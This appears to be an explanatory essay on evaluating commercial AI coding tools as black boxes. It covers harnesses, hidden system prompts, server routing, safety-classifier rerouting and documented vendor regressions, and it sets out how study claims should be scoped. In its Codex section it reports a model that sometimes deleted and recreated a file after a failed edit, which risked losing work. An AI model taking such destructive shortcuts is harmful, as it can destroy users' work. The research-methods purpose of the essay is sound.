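# Evaluating commercial AI coding tools as black boxes

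## What happens between a prompt and a coding tool's output

An AI coding tool writes or changes software at a programmer's request. The best known include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub Copilot. *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025) found 58 such products in mid-2025. It describes a move from autocomplete to chat windows and then to agents, which read files, run commands and edit code over many steps with little supervision. Most people who compare these tools use black-box evaluation, which means judging a system only by its inputs and outputs, because they cannot see what the vendor does in between.

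The coding tool a user gets consists of a model, a harness and the vendor's servers. The model is a trained language model that turns text input into text output. It cannot open a file on its own. The harness (some sources say "scaffold") is the program around the model. It assembles the model's input, gives the model tools, runs its actions and decides when to stop. Anthropic writes in its documentation, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Some coding products have no harness in this sense. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) excludes classic inline autocomplete, which continues the code at the cursor and keeps no record of a task.

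### From the prompt to the request

Suppose a programmer types "fix this failing test" into a coding tool. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the visible steps for a nearly identical request: run the test suite, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. These steps come from a loop in which the harness sends text to the model, the model returns text that names a tool to use, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the next input. One bug fix can take dozens of rounds.

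The four words the programmer typed are a tiny part of what the model receives. The client, the part of the tool that runs on the user's machine, puts a system prompt before them, which contains the vendor's instructions on how to behave. Claude Code's system prompt has a dozen or more named sections, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the source code of eleven harnesses. The client also adds descriptions of the available tools, the project's instruction file, the state of its version control, the earlier conversation, and up to 200 lines of notes that the tool saved in past sessions. Claude Code adds reminders as the work goes on, too. If the model follows a rule the user never wrote, such as crediting a co-author in a commit, Anthropic suggests a reminder as the likely source. Two programmers can type the same words in the same repository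 and send different requests if one of them has months of saved notes.

Next, account settings help determine which model receives the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the short name "sonnet" means Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud reseller. The settings also fix the reasoning effort, which is how much the model thinks before it answers. The default effort is medium on Opus 5.5 and high on the older Opus 5, and an employer can cap it. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that effort also governs how many files the model reads and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. When a test fails, the effort level could therefore determine whether the tool finds the bug or fixes only the symptom.

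Feature flags, which let a vendor turn a behaviour on or off for some users without a new release, are harder to keep track of. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral's coding tool, Mistral Vibe, uses one to choose between variants of its system prompt. In Claude Code, they found experimental word limits on the model's replies that applied only in Anthropic's internal builds, while builds for outside users gave the model a vaguer instruction to be brief.

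The Codex client fetches its system prompt from OpenAI's server, with a separate prompt for each model and a bundled copy as a fallback. The prompt can therefore change even if a researcher freezes the version of Codex. For example, the prompt for GPT-5.2 included a rule against attempting to fix unrelated bugs, but the prompt for GPT-5.6 has no such rule. This difference could affect results in a study that scores bug fixes by how little unrelated code they change.

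### On the vendor's servers

Once the request leaves the machine, the vendor can inspect it and route it, which means sending it to one of several models or servers by a rule the user may not see. Routing can also happen in the client. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, uses a chain of rules and classifiers to pick a Gemini model for each request. Outsiders know this because Google published the code, but in June 2026 Google replaced the tool's consumer service with a closed-source successor.

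Anthropic documents a different kind of switch, triggered by the safety classifiers that run with its newer models. When a classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5 as cybersecurity work, Claude Code re-runs the request on Opus 4.8 and stays on that model for the rest of the session. Claude Code shows a notice in the main conversation. Even an ordinary prompt can cause the switch, because the first request also includes the project's instruction file and version-control status, and Anthropic warns that these alone can trigger the classifier in a repository with security material. Results on a benchmark built from security bugs could easily come from Opus 4.8 but be labeled "Opus 5.5".

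The model then computes a probability for every possible token (a word or piece of a word) at each position in its output, and the server draws one according to its sampling settings. Identical requests can therefore produce different code. Rounding also varies slightly with the chip and batch size, which can change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and one different token early on may lead the agent to a different file. The vendor can also filter or withhold output before it reaches the user. For instance, interactive Claude Code sessions receive the model's reasoning in redacted form by default, though the user pays for all the reasoning tokens.

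Vendor-side processing is anything the vendor's program or servers do to the input, the choice of model or the output without the user asking for it and perhaps without the user seeing it. The term includes what the client program does on the user's own laptop, because that can also be hidden from the user.

### From the model's text to a changed file

The model returns a proposed edit as text, and harnesses differ in how closely that text must match the file. Claude Code requires the passage being replaced to match exactly one place in the file, and otherwise returns an error to the model. Gemini CLI tries an exact match, then progressively looser ones, and if they all fail it calls a model to repair the edit. The same slightly wrong edit could therefore be rejected by Claude Code but applied by Gemini CLI and fix a failing test. Stopping rules also differ. Gemini CLI aborts after five identical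 tool calls in a row, while Barbaste and colleagues found no automatic check for such loops in Claude Code.

In long sessions, the harness also replaces the conversation history with a summary when the text nears the limit of what the model can take in. This is called compaction. In the set-up of *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of long-running software work, Claude Code compacted at about 160,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, and Codex at about 245,000 of 272,000. Anthropic cautions that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A rule in the first message, such as "don't touch the test itself", might be missing from one tool's context but still present in the other's at the same point in the task.

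How much of this a user can see depends on what they record. A session trace is a record of the prompts, responses, tool calls and results of one run, and Claude Code writes one to a plain text file on the user's machine. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that Claude Code can also export usage figures and events through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. Another setting logs the full request and response of every model call, according to documentation from the monitoring service LangWatch. Even this log covers only what the client sent and received.

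The table takes Claude Code with full logging as its base case. Other tools may show more or less.

| Step | What it can change in the result | Where the user can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Client adds the system prompt and tool descriptions | Which actions are possible; habits such as committing code | Only in logs of the raw requests |
| Client adds project files, saved notes and earlier conversation | The facts and rules the model works from | On their own machine |
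| Settings fix the model and effort | Ability, thoroughness, cost | On their own machine |
| Feature flags and server-delivered prompts alter the request | Any of the above, for some users only | Altered text only in logs; the flag behind it often not at all |
| Servers classify and route the request | Which model answers | On their own machine if the tool shows a notice; otherwise not at all |
| Model runs on particular hardware with particular sampling | The exact output, and so the path the agent takes | Not at all |
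| Servers filter or redact the output | Refusals, missing text or reasoning | A refusal on their own machine; a silent filter not at all |
| Client parses the output, retries and applies the edit | Whether a near-miss edit succeeds | Final edit on their own machine; failed attempts only in logs |
| Harness compacts a long conversation | Which early instructions survive | Only in logs, where the summary replaces the history |

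### What a harness is made of

Barbaste and colleagues grouped the components of the eleven harnesses they studied into seven subsystems. The smallest harness is Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool built to show how much a model can do with very little supporting software.

| Subsystem | Job | In Mini-SWE-Agent | In a production harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls and actions; decides when to stop | A simple loop | Claude Code runs file reads in parallel but edits one at a time |
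| Model integration | Builds the prompt and talks to the model's server | One template, one call | Codex fetches a prompt for each model from OpenAI |
| Tools and actions | Defines what the agent can do | A command line | Claude Code has 43 tools and loads some only on demand |
| Memory and context | Rations the model's input; keeps notes between sessions | The whole history, uncut | In Codex, a background agent compiles notes from past sessions |
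| Safety and permissions | Allows, blocks or asks about actions | Limits on cost, steps and time | Codex combines written rules, a model that reviews actions, and a sandbox |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates helper agents | None | In Claude Code, agents can start further agents |
| Extensibility | Lets users add abilities | Bare programming interfaces | Codex installs plugins from marketplaces |

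Mini-SWE-Agent does all this in roughly 100 lines of core code, although its full source tree is nearer 5,000 lines. Codex has about 1.1 million. Despite its size, Mini-SWE-Agent scored at least 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, compared with 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex, according to the vendors' and developers' own figures from spring 2026. These scores come from different models on different dates, so they can't rank the harnesses, but they suggest that a very small harness can be enough for this kind of task. Much of the code in Codex is for other features, such as plugins and voice, that coding benchmarks don't measure.

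Codex is open source, but Claude Code is not, so the study relied on a copy of Claude Code's source that leaked in March 2026. Anthropic had released many more versions by July, so the current program may differ from that copy.

The model and the harness are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, gives OpenAI's GPT models a different editing tool from the one it gives other models, so switching from a GPT model to another model also changes part of the harness. Models can also be trained to suit the harness. *SWE-Milestone* notes that OpenAI trained the models in Codex to continue working across compactions. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) concludes that research should focus on how the components interact, and that a model with a prompt is too small a unit to study. That seems right for describing these tools, but it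 is less useful to someone who has to identify which component made the difference.

### Confounders and attribution

Attribution means identifying which part of the system, or which change, caused a result. The usual obstacle is a confounder, a factor other than the one being tested that differs between the compared conditions and affects the result.

In a hypothetical study, a researcher on Anthropic's Pro plan compares two prompts by giving Claude Code the same 40 failing tests with each. It fixes 22 with prompt A and, a week later, 28 with prompt B. The researcher left the model on its default setting, and between the two runs the client updated itself to version 2.1.280, which changed the Pro plan's default from Sonnet 5 at high effort to Opus 5.5 at medium effort. The six extra fixes could come from the change in prompt, model or effort, or from the luck of sampling.

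A careful researcher would notice this change, since Anthropic documents it and the tool displays the model's name. A change of the same size on the server might leave no visible sign, and vendors have made changes that users learned of only later. When the two runs are a week apart, any changes to the tool during that week confound the comparison.

A researcher's convincing explanation of why prompt B works does little to show that the prompt caused the result, because the explanation would fit the numbers just as well if the model alone had caused it. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) make a similar point about social simulations in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, where they note that reproducing a pattern does not show that the proposed mechanism produced it.

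### What black-box access rules out

The general problem predates today's coding agents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access gives full access to them, including the model's weights. Outside-the-box access covers background information such as source code, documentation and deployment details.

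One objection to black-box audits is that they prevent an auditor from studying a system's components separately. Engineers normally trace a fault by testing the parts one at a time, but an auditor with only black-box access may not even know what the parts are. For example, if a system with a filter on its input or output declines a request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model declined it or the filter blocked it. More queries do not settle the question, because every query passes through the same combination of parts.

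Casper and colleagues were writing about audits for safety and regulation, so their argument needs some adjustment for coding tools. Much of a coding tool runs on the user's own machine, where a researcher can log its requests and sometimes read its source. That is closer to grey-box access, with some outside-the-box access. A researcher can also run the same model in a different harness, which at least roughly separates the effects of the model from those of the harness. On the server side, the objection still applies in full. Routing, filtering and sampling all happen between the client's request and the server's response, and a researcher can't separate their effects using logs from the user's machine.

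Hidden processing between the prompt and the output affects which claims a study can support. "Claude Code, with default settings and prompt B, fixed 28 of these 40 tests in the study's second week" is a product-level claim, meaning it is about the whole tool as shipped at a stated time. Hidden processing does not undermine this claim, because that processing is part of the product. "Prompt B is better than prompt A" is a component-level claim, meaning it is about one part, such as the model, the prompt or the harness. It holds only if the other parts stayed the same or varied in a way that favoured neither prompt. Even a product-level claim needs a date because of drift, which is a change in a tool's behaviour over time under the same name and settings.

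## Documented cases of hidden changes in coding tools

Vendors rarely explain drift, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an investigation into complaints that a coding tool had become worse. The reports give causes, often dates, and occasionally the size of the effect. These details are enough to work out how some of the changes would have affected a study running at the time.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

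In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that the tool had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes. All three were in the software around the model, so they did not affect developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. The company explained the new default in an in-product dialog. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic added a startup notice and a new effort selector. Complaints continued, and Anthropic reversed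 the change on 7 April.

Starting on 26 March, a bug in Claude Code repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation history. This reasoning normally stays in the history so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers also cache the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper, but they drop it from the cache after a period of inactivity. To reduce the cost of resuming a session after more than an hour idle, Anthropic intended the client to clear old reasoning once. Instead, the client cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the client cleared even the reasoning from the current turn.

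Users found that the tool forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices. The shortened requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits early. Version 2.1.101 fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to counter this. The instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It may have developed from the internal word limits that Barbaste and colleagues found in the leaked source code.

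Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the new prompt line. During the investigation, Anthropic ran ablations on a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. The company says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the 3% drop may not be due to that line alone.

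The table shows how the three changes overlapped. It counts the day of each change or fix as affected.

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Reasoning bug after an idle hour | Brevity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 March | High | No | No |
| 4–25 March | **Medium** | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | **Medium** | **Yes** | No |
| 7–10 April | High again from the 7th | **Yes** | No |
| 11–15 April | High | No | No |
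| 16–20 April | High or above | No | **Yes** |
| From 21 April | High or above | No | No |

A study that used default settings could have encountered at least one of the changes on 43 of the 48 days from 4 March to 20 April, all except 11 to 15 April. A researcher could have avoided two of the changes without knowing about them. Setting the effort to high by hand should have cancelled the first change, and never leaving a session idle for an hour would have avoided the bug. A study that did both would have encountered only the brevity instruction.

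Freezing the client's version, a common precaution, could have made things worse here. The bug was in the requests the client sent, so a researcher who froze a version from early April would probably have kept the bug long after Anthropic fixed it for everyone else.

The brevity instruction also applied to Opus 4.7 for its first five days. If a researcher had tested the model in Claude Code that week and compared its scores with Opus 4.6 scores from the week before, only the new model would have been at a disadvantage. Testing both models in the same week would have been fairer, since both lost 3% on the evaluation that showed the effect. In a study of 40 tasks, a 3% drop is about one task, which can't be distinguished from chance.

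### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

An automated benchmark would almost certainly have missed the reasoning bug. A typical benchmark starts a new session for each task, sends each request as soon as the previous step finishes, and closes the session when the agent stops, so no session sits idle for an hour unless something like a rate limit pauses the run. But a programmer who left a session open over a long lunch would trigger the bug on returning to it. A benchmark run on 1 April could therefore have measured automated use accurately while overstating how well the tool worked for people using it interactively.

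Anthropic's checks went beyond benchmarks, but the bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran on the server and only inside the company. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the builds that outside users had. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. It doesn't say what share of sessions the bug affected.

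Of the other two changes, the switch to medium effort caused a loss in quality that Anthropic's tests had detected, but the company accepted it in exchange for shorter waits. The tests of the brevity instruction were too narrow to detect a small loss. Each change also reached different users on a different schedule, so users seemed to be describing a general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing their complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

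Anthropic told users about the effort change at the time but mentions no such notice for the other two changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who objected that the company had published benchmark scores under one system prompt and then introduced new ones without notice. The article also mentions one user's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude Code was doing less research before making edits.

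Another user claimed that the brevity instructions stayed in the prompt after 20 April, and InfoQ treats this as confirmed. But the phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", do not match the word limits Anthropic withdrew. They sound more like the vaguer request for brevity already in the public builds. The user also reported that a workaround improved the output, but this is weak evidence about the word limits because the workaround targeted five problems at once.

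To prevent a repeat, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public build, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. Gradual releases protect users but create a problem for researchers, because two accounts can get different behaviour on the same day and their users may not know which version they have.

In March 2026, Anthropic tested shorter plans on some users of Claude Code's plan mode, in which the tool proposes a plan before it edits anything. If a researcher ran prompt A on one account and prompt B on another, a test like this could produce a difference that had nothing to do with the prompts. Running both prompts on the same account would remove that risk only if the account stayed in the same test group throughout.

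### Faults on Anthropic's servers in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Unlike the spring 2026 changes, these bugs affected the API. They were in the servers, so a researcher who called the model directly instead of using Claude Code could still have encountered them.

On 5 August, Anthropic's servers began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to machines set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic greatly increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

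The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. For an agent that makes dozens of requests per task, a few tasks would have run mostly on the wrong servers and most would have had no misrouted requests, whereas random misrouting would have put a few bad steps in many tasks. If the routing had been perfectly sticky and sessions were of similar length, about six of 40 tasks started in the worst hour would have run entirely on the wrong servers. Retrying within the same session would not have helped, because the new requests would probably have gone to the same servers.

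A faulty setting on Anthropic's TPUs (Google's AI chips) occasionally caused its models to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The fault began on 25 August and lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. The syntax errors were harder to recognise as a fault than the Thai characters because they looked like ordinary mistakes by the model.

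The last fault was in the step where the server picks the next token. The model's probabilities were in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler moved some of the calculations to 32 bits. The 16-bit and 32-bit calculations could then give different results for which token was most probable, and the server sometimes dropped that token from the list of candidates. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

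Anthropic says the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, which to an outside researcher would look like the normal randomness of sampling. The company confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the code there on 4 September. It withdrew the code from Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms. It suspected that Sonnet 4 had the bug too but could not reproduce it there.

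Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. An agent that writes a syntax error can run the tests, see the error and fix it, so the final score stays the same while the number of steps goes up. Researchers who record only whether a task passed would miss the extra steps. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read, and the symptoms differed from one platform to another.

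Those platform differences alone could distort a comparison. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the output corruption did not affect any outside platform. The same model could therefore have looked better on Bedrock than on Anthropic's own service in late August. Anthropic did not announce any of the three faults when they began. According to its status page entry *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes by 12 September. It linked to the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the misrouting started.

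In the postmortem, the company also says that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check this claim about intent directly, but an accidental drop in quality would have harmed a researcher's results as much as a deliberate one.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI received similar complaints about Codex after it launched the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. Thibault Sottiaux (Tibo), who leads Codex, assigned a team to the problem full-time for a week. On 31 October, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found several small problems and a shift in how people used the tool, but no single large fault that explained a steady decline.

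The team first simplified the system by removing over 60 feature flags, starting to remove 80 more, and moving all OpenAI staff to the same set-up as outside users. It also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had served it. With this many flags, a researcher can learn little from a version number. Sixty independent on-off flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, though most would never occur in practice.

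Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, and OpenAI took those machines out of service. An analysis of Codex user retention gave this finding some support. Tibo doesn't say how large the loss was. Users could not choose the hardware or tell which type had processed their request.

Compacting long conversations also hurt performance, which fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. More sessions were using compaction over time. The team changed the process so that it no longer made summaries of summaries, and added a warning to start new conversations when possible. A benchmark of short tasks would have missed this loss, and evaluators who saw it in longer tasks might have wrongly attributed it to the model.

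Another bug, in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce, pushed the model into unfamiliar token sequences and made it switch languages mid-sentence. In Tibo's example, an answer about a C# project changes to Korean near the end. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. In rare cases, the model also deleted and recreated a file after failing to edit it, which could lose work if the agent was interrupted between the two steps.

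The team ruled out a longer list of possible causes. It ran evaluations on every version of the Codex command-line client from 0.40 onward, and the only difference it reports is that version 0.45 did equally well on a number of evaluations with about 10% fewer tokens. It also evaluated two months of prompt changes and found that they had not contributed to any decline. Turning on web search had not contributed either, and errors in setting the working directory had not become more common. Response times had improved overall, despite user complaints that tasks took longer, though a caching problem could add 50 milliseconds to a request.

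The team also examined the Responses API, the service that passes text between the Codex client and the model. Engineers reviewed over 100 code changes and compared the raw tokens that reached the model in versions spanning several months. The only difference they found was two extra newline characters around the description of the tools, which they concluded had no effect on performance.

These null results call for some caution because Tibo gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Anthropic's first tests of the brevity instruction also showed no drop, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop. OpenAI's results make a large effect from the prompt changes unlikely, but the tests could have missed a small one.

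However, most of the changes that OpenAI checked apparently had no effect on results, so they would not have confounded a study. A researcher who compares two request logs and finds two extra newlines need not discard the results for that reason alone.

Part of the change came from users, who connected more outside tools to Codex over time. OpenAI's evaluations favoured simpler set-ups, so some users may have seen worse results because their own set-ups had become more complicated. A researcher who adds tools or instruction files during a study could likewise blame the vendor for a decline caused by those additions.

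In August 2026, the Codex team announced more fixes, this time for faults that had been quietly using up customers' quotas. *Claude Code额度“明升实降”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Tibo expected the same quota to go 10% to 50% further, depending on how people used the tool. That is a large change for a study that measures cost per task or runs until the quota is gone. The article doesn't report any change in code quality, but quota use and code quality can be connected. In the spring, the Claude Code bug that deleted reasoning probably also drained usage limits.

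### Requests that reached a different model

In February 2026, OpenAI deliberately gave some Codex users who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex answers from the older GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as having high cybersecurity capability, so it used automated classifiers to look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that the classifiers could flag innocent work.

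The policy was public, but at first a user could easily miss the switch in a particular session. Only the latest alpha version of the command-line client showed a notice, and OpenAI said other clients would get one within days. In the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user reported turning on detailed logging after noticing Codex slow down, and finding "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field of a response from 12 February. The client's settings still named the model the user had asked for, so a study that recorded only the settings would have mislabelled those results.

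The checks also worked partly at the account level. OpenAI told affected users to verify their identity to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and said it planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases. Until then, a researcher who ran security tasks in the morning might have got GPT-5.2 for unrelated tasks in the afternoon, so the order of the tasks could have affected which model answered them.

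On 20 July 2026, GitHub automatically rerouted Copilot traffic for a different reason, to limit the damage after the provider of GPT-5.3-Codex began returning errors. GitHub's status-page incident report, *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026), has updates from 16:03 to 18:37 UTC. GitHub doesn't say where the traffic went. It could have gone to a different model or to another copy of the same one, which would affect a study very differently. Some requests also failed, so a script that counted every unfinished task as a failure would have recorded the outage as a weakness of the model.

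The client can also bring in another model. An InfoQ article reports complaints from Reddit users that Claude Code handed parts of a task to Haiku, Anthropic's cheaper model, more often than they expected. They could see this only in verbose logs. The main model is still the one the user chose, so labeling a result "Opus 4.7" would be accurate but incomplete.

### Limits on machine-learning work

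In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed new measures that limited Claude Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at building leading language models, such as work on training infrastructure, but it did not tell users when the measures were applied. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the disclosure from the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model). Fable 5 continued to answer these requests, whereas when its filters for cybersecurity and biology activated, the user saw a notice and got a less powerful model.

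According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure is an average over all users, most of whom never write code for training language models. The share could be far higher in a benchmark made up of such tasks, and nothing in the session would have shown which answers were affected. The same applies to OpenAI's "very small portion" of rerouted traffic when the benchmark is about security.

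After a public outcry, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limits visible, as Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice. In a statement that frb posted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company said it had hidden the limits because it could release hidden safeguards quickly and aim them more narrowly, whereas visible ones take longer to make robust because people can probe them. Other vendors have the same incentive, so researchers can't assume that every safeguard will be visible.

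Similar complaints returned in November 2026, when a software developer accused Claude models of sabotaging machine-learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company does not degrade answers about such research "at serving time", but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. These included work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

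A limit from training is part of the model, so it should not vary by harness or by day. It would not confound a comparison of two prompts on Fable 5.2. It could mislead someone who judged the model's general programming ability by its poor kernel code, or someone who replaced an older model and its harness at the same time and then blamed the new harness for worse kernel code. A user can't tell from the output alone whether the vendor limited a skill in training or is suppressing it on a server.

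### Layer, duration and visibility

These cases are not a representative sample of hidden changes. Most came to light because users complained, and people seldom complain when a tool gets better. Vendors also have little reason to publish a postmortem about an improvement, though an unannounced one halfway through a study would distort a comparison as much as a fault would. The table therefore shows where changes have occurred and what a user could have noticed at the time, but not how often tools change.

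| Case | Layer | Duration | What users could see at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: medium effort by default | Client settings | 34 days | A dialog and the effort setting |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Harness | 15 days | No notice; forgetful behaviour |
| Claude Code: brevity instruction | System prompt | 4 days | No notice; the new text in logs of raw requests |
| Claude: misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | Server routing | 30 days until the first fix; longer on some platforms | Worse answers |
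| Claude: corrupted output | Server hardware settings | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model | Stray characters or syntax errors |
| Claude: missing top tokens | Server sampling | About 10 days on Haiku 3.5, 18 on Opus 3 | Worse answers, inconsistently |
| Codex: weaker older hardware | Server hardware | Not published | Nothing that identified the hardware |
| Codex: repeated compaction | Harness | Built into long sessions | Compactions in the session; not their cost |
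| Codex: language switching | Server sampling | Not published | Foreign text in an answer |
| Codex: flagged requests to GPT-5.2 | Server routing | A standing policy from February 2026 | The model's name in logs; later a notice |
| Copilot: rerouting in an outage | Server routing | About 2.5 hours | A status page that named no destination |
| Fable 5: hidden limits on AI development | Server safeguards | Until a change of policy in June 2026 | The system card; nothing in the session |
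| Fable 5.2: limits on AI research skills | Model training | The life of the model | Nothing in the session |

The layer where a change occurs largely determines what a researcher can recover afterwards. Someone who had saved the raw requests from Claude Code in April 2026 could have found the brevity instruction and the date it arrived, even without Anthropic's explanation. In August 2025, users could not have identified a misrouted Sonnet 4 request from logs on their own machines, and only repeated tests over time might have detected the decline. Researchers can also miss changes that are announced openly. Anthropic explained the move to medium effort in a dialog, which nobody would see if a script were running Claude Code overnight.

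## Deciding what the study can make a claim about

A researcher can't stop a vendor from changing a coding tool during a study, but can often choose a claim that would still be true if the tool changed. This choice should be made at the start, because it determines what the study has to keep the same.

Studies of coding tools make three kinds of claim. Product-level claims are about a whole tool, and a company choosing a tool needs only this kind. Within-tool claims are about the effect of a prompt, an instruction file or a setting inside one tool, such as "in Claude Code that week, prompt B led to more fixes than prompt A". These are enough for a team writing its own instruction file. Component-level claims are about one part of a tool. Researchers often want these, but they are the hardest to support.

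### What each claim has to hold fixed

The result of one run on a given task depends on six inputs:

*Y* = *f*(*P*, *H*, *M*, *S*, *E*, *t*) + noise

*P* is the user's prompt. *H* is the harness, including its hidden system prompt, and *M* is the model. *S* is the service, meaning the vendor's routing, filtering, sampling and hardware. *E* is the environment: the repository, the instruction files, the saved notes, the account and the machine. The date, *t*, has little effect by itself, but the formula includes it because the vendor can change *H*, *M* and *S* without notice, and the date may be the only clue to which versions a researcher got. The noise is random variation from sampling.

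| Input | Product-level claim: tool X against tool Y | Within-tool claim: prompt A against prompt B | Component-level claim: one model against another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Same | **Differs** | Same |
| Harness | Free to differ | Same, or the same mix for both prompts | Same |
| Model | Free to differ | Same, or the same mix for both prompts | **Differs** |
| Service | Free to differ | Same, or the same mix for both prompts | Same, which outsiders can rarely check |
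| Environment | Same | Same | Same |
| Date | Same period, stated | Same period, stated | Same period, stated |

Random assignment can give two prompts the same mix of tool versions. If a researcher flips a coin before each run to choose between prompts A and B, a hidden change halfway through the study affects both prompts about equally. The difference in results is then the average effect of the prompt over the versions the vendor served, even if the researcher never learns what those versions were.

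The vendor's servers can also handle a session differently depending on the prompt. Suppose prompt B mentions an exploit, and a safety classifier moves sessions that use it from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. The randomized comparison still correctly measures what happens to a user who types prompt B into Claude Code, but it no longer measures how Opus 5.5 responds to that prompt.

A study of a single tool cannot support a component-level claim about a prompt, because such a claim requires the difference between prompts A and B to be similar for other values of *H*, *M* and *S*. In statistical terms, the prompt must not interact strongly with the rest of the system.

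### Why a prompt's effect may not carry over

Strong interactions between prompt and tool are likely because the tool already has instructions of its own, and the user's prompt is added to them. Suppose an agent fixes 60% of a set of bugs when it skips the tests and 75% when it runs them, and prompt B adds an instruction to run the tests. Prompt B would raise the fix rate by 15 points in a tool where the agent would otherwise skip the tests, but would have no effect in a tool whose system prompt already requires them. A randomised trial would correctly measure the prompt's effect in each tool. But a researcher who tried only the second tool might report that telling an agent to run tests is useless, even though running them raises the fix rate by 15 points.

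The same duplication can happen in real tools. Codex's system prompt for GPT-5.2 includes a rule to leave unrelated bugs alone, but its prompt for GPT-5.6 does not, so a user's request to leave them alone would repeat an existing rule only with GPT-5.2.

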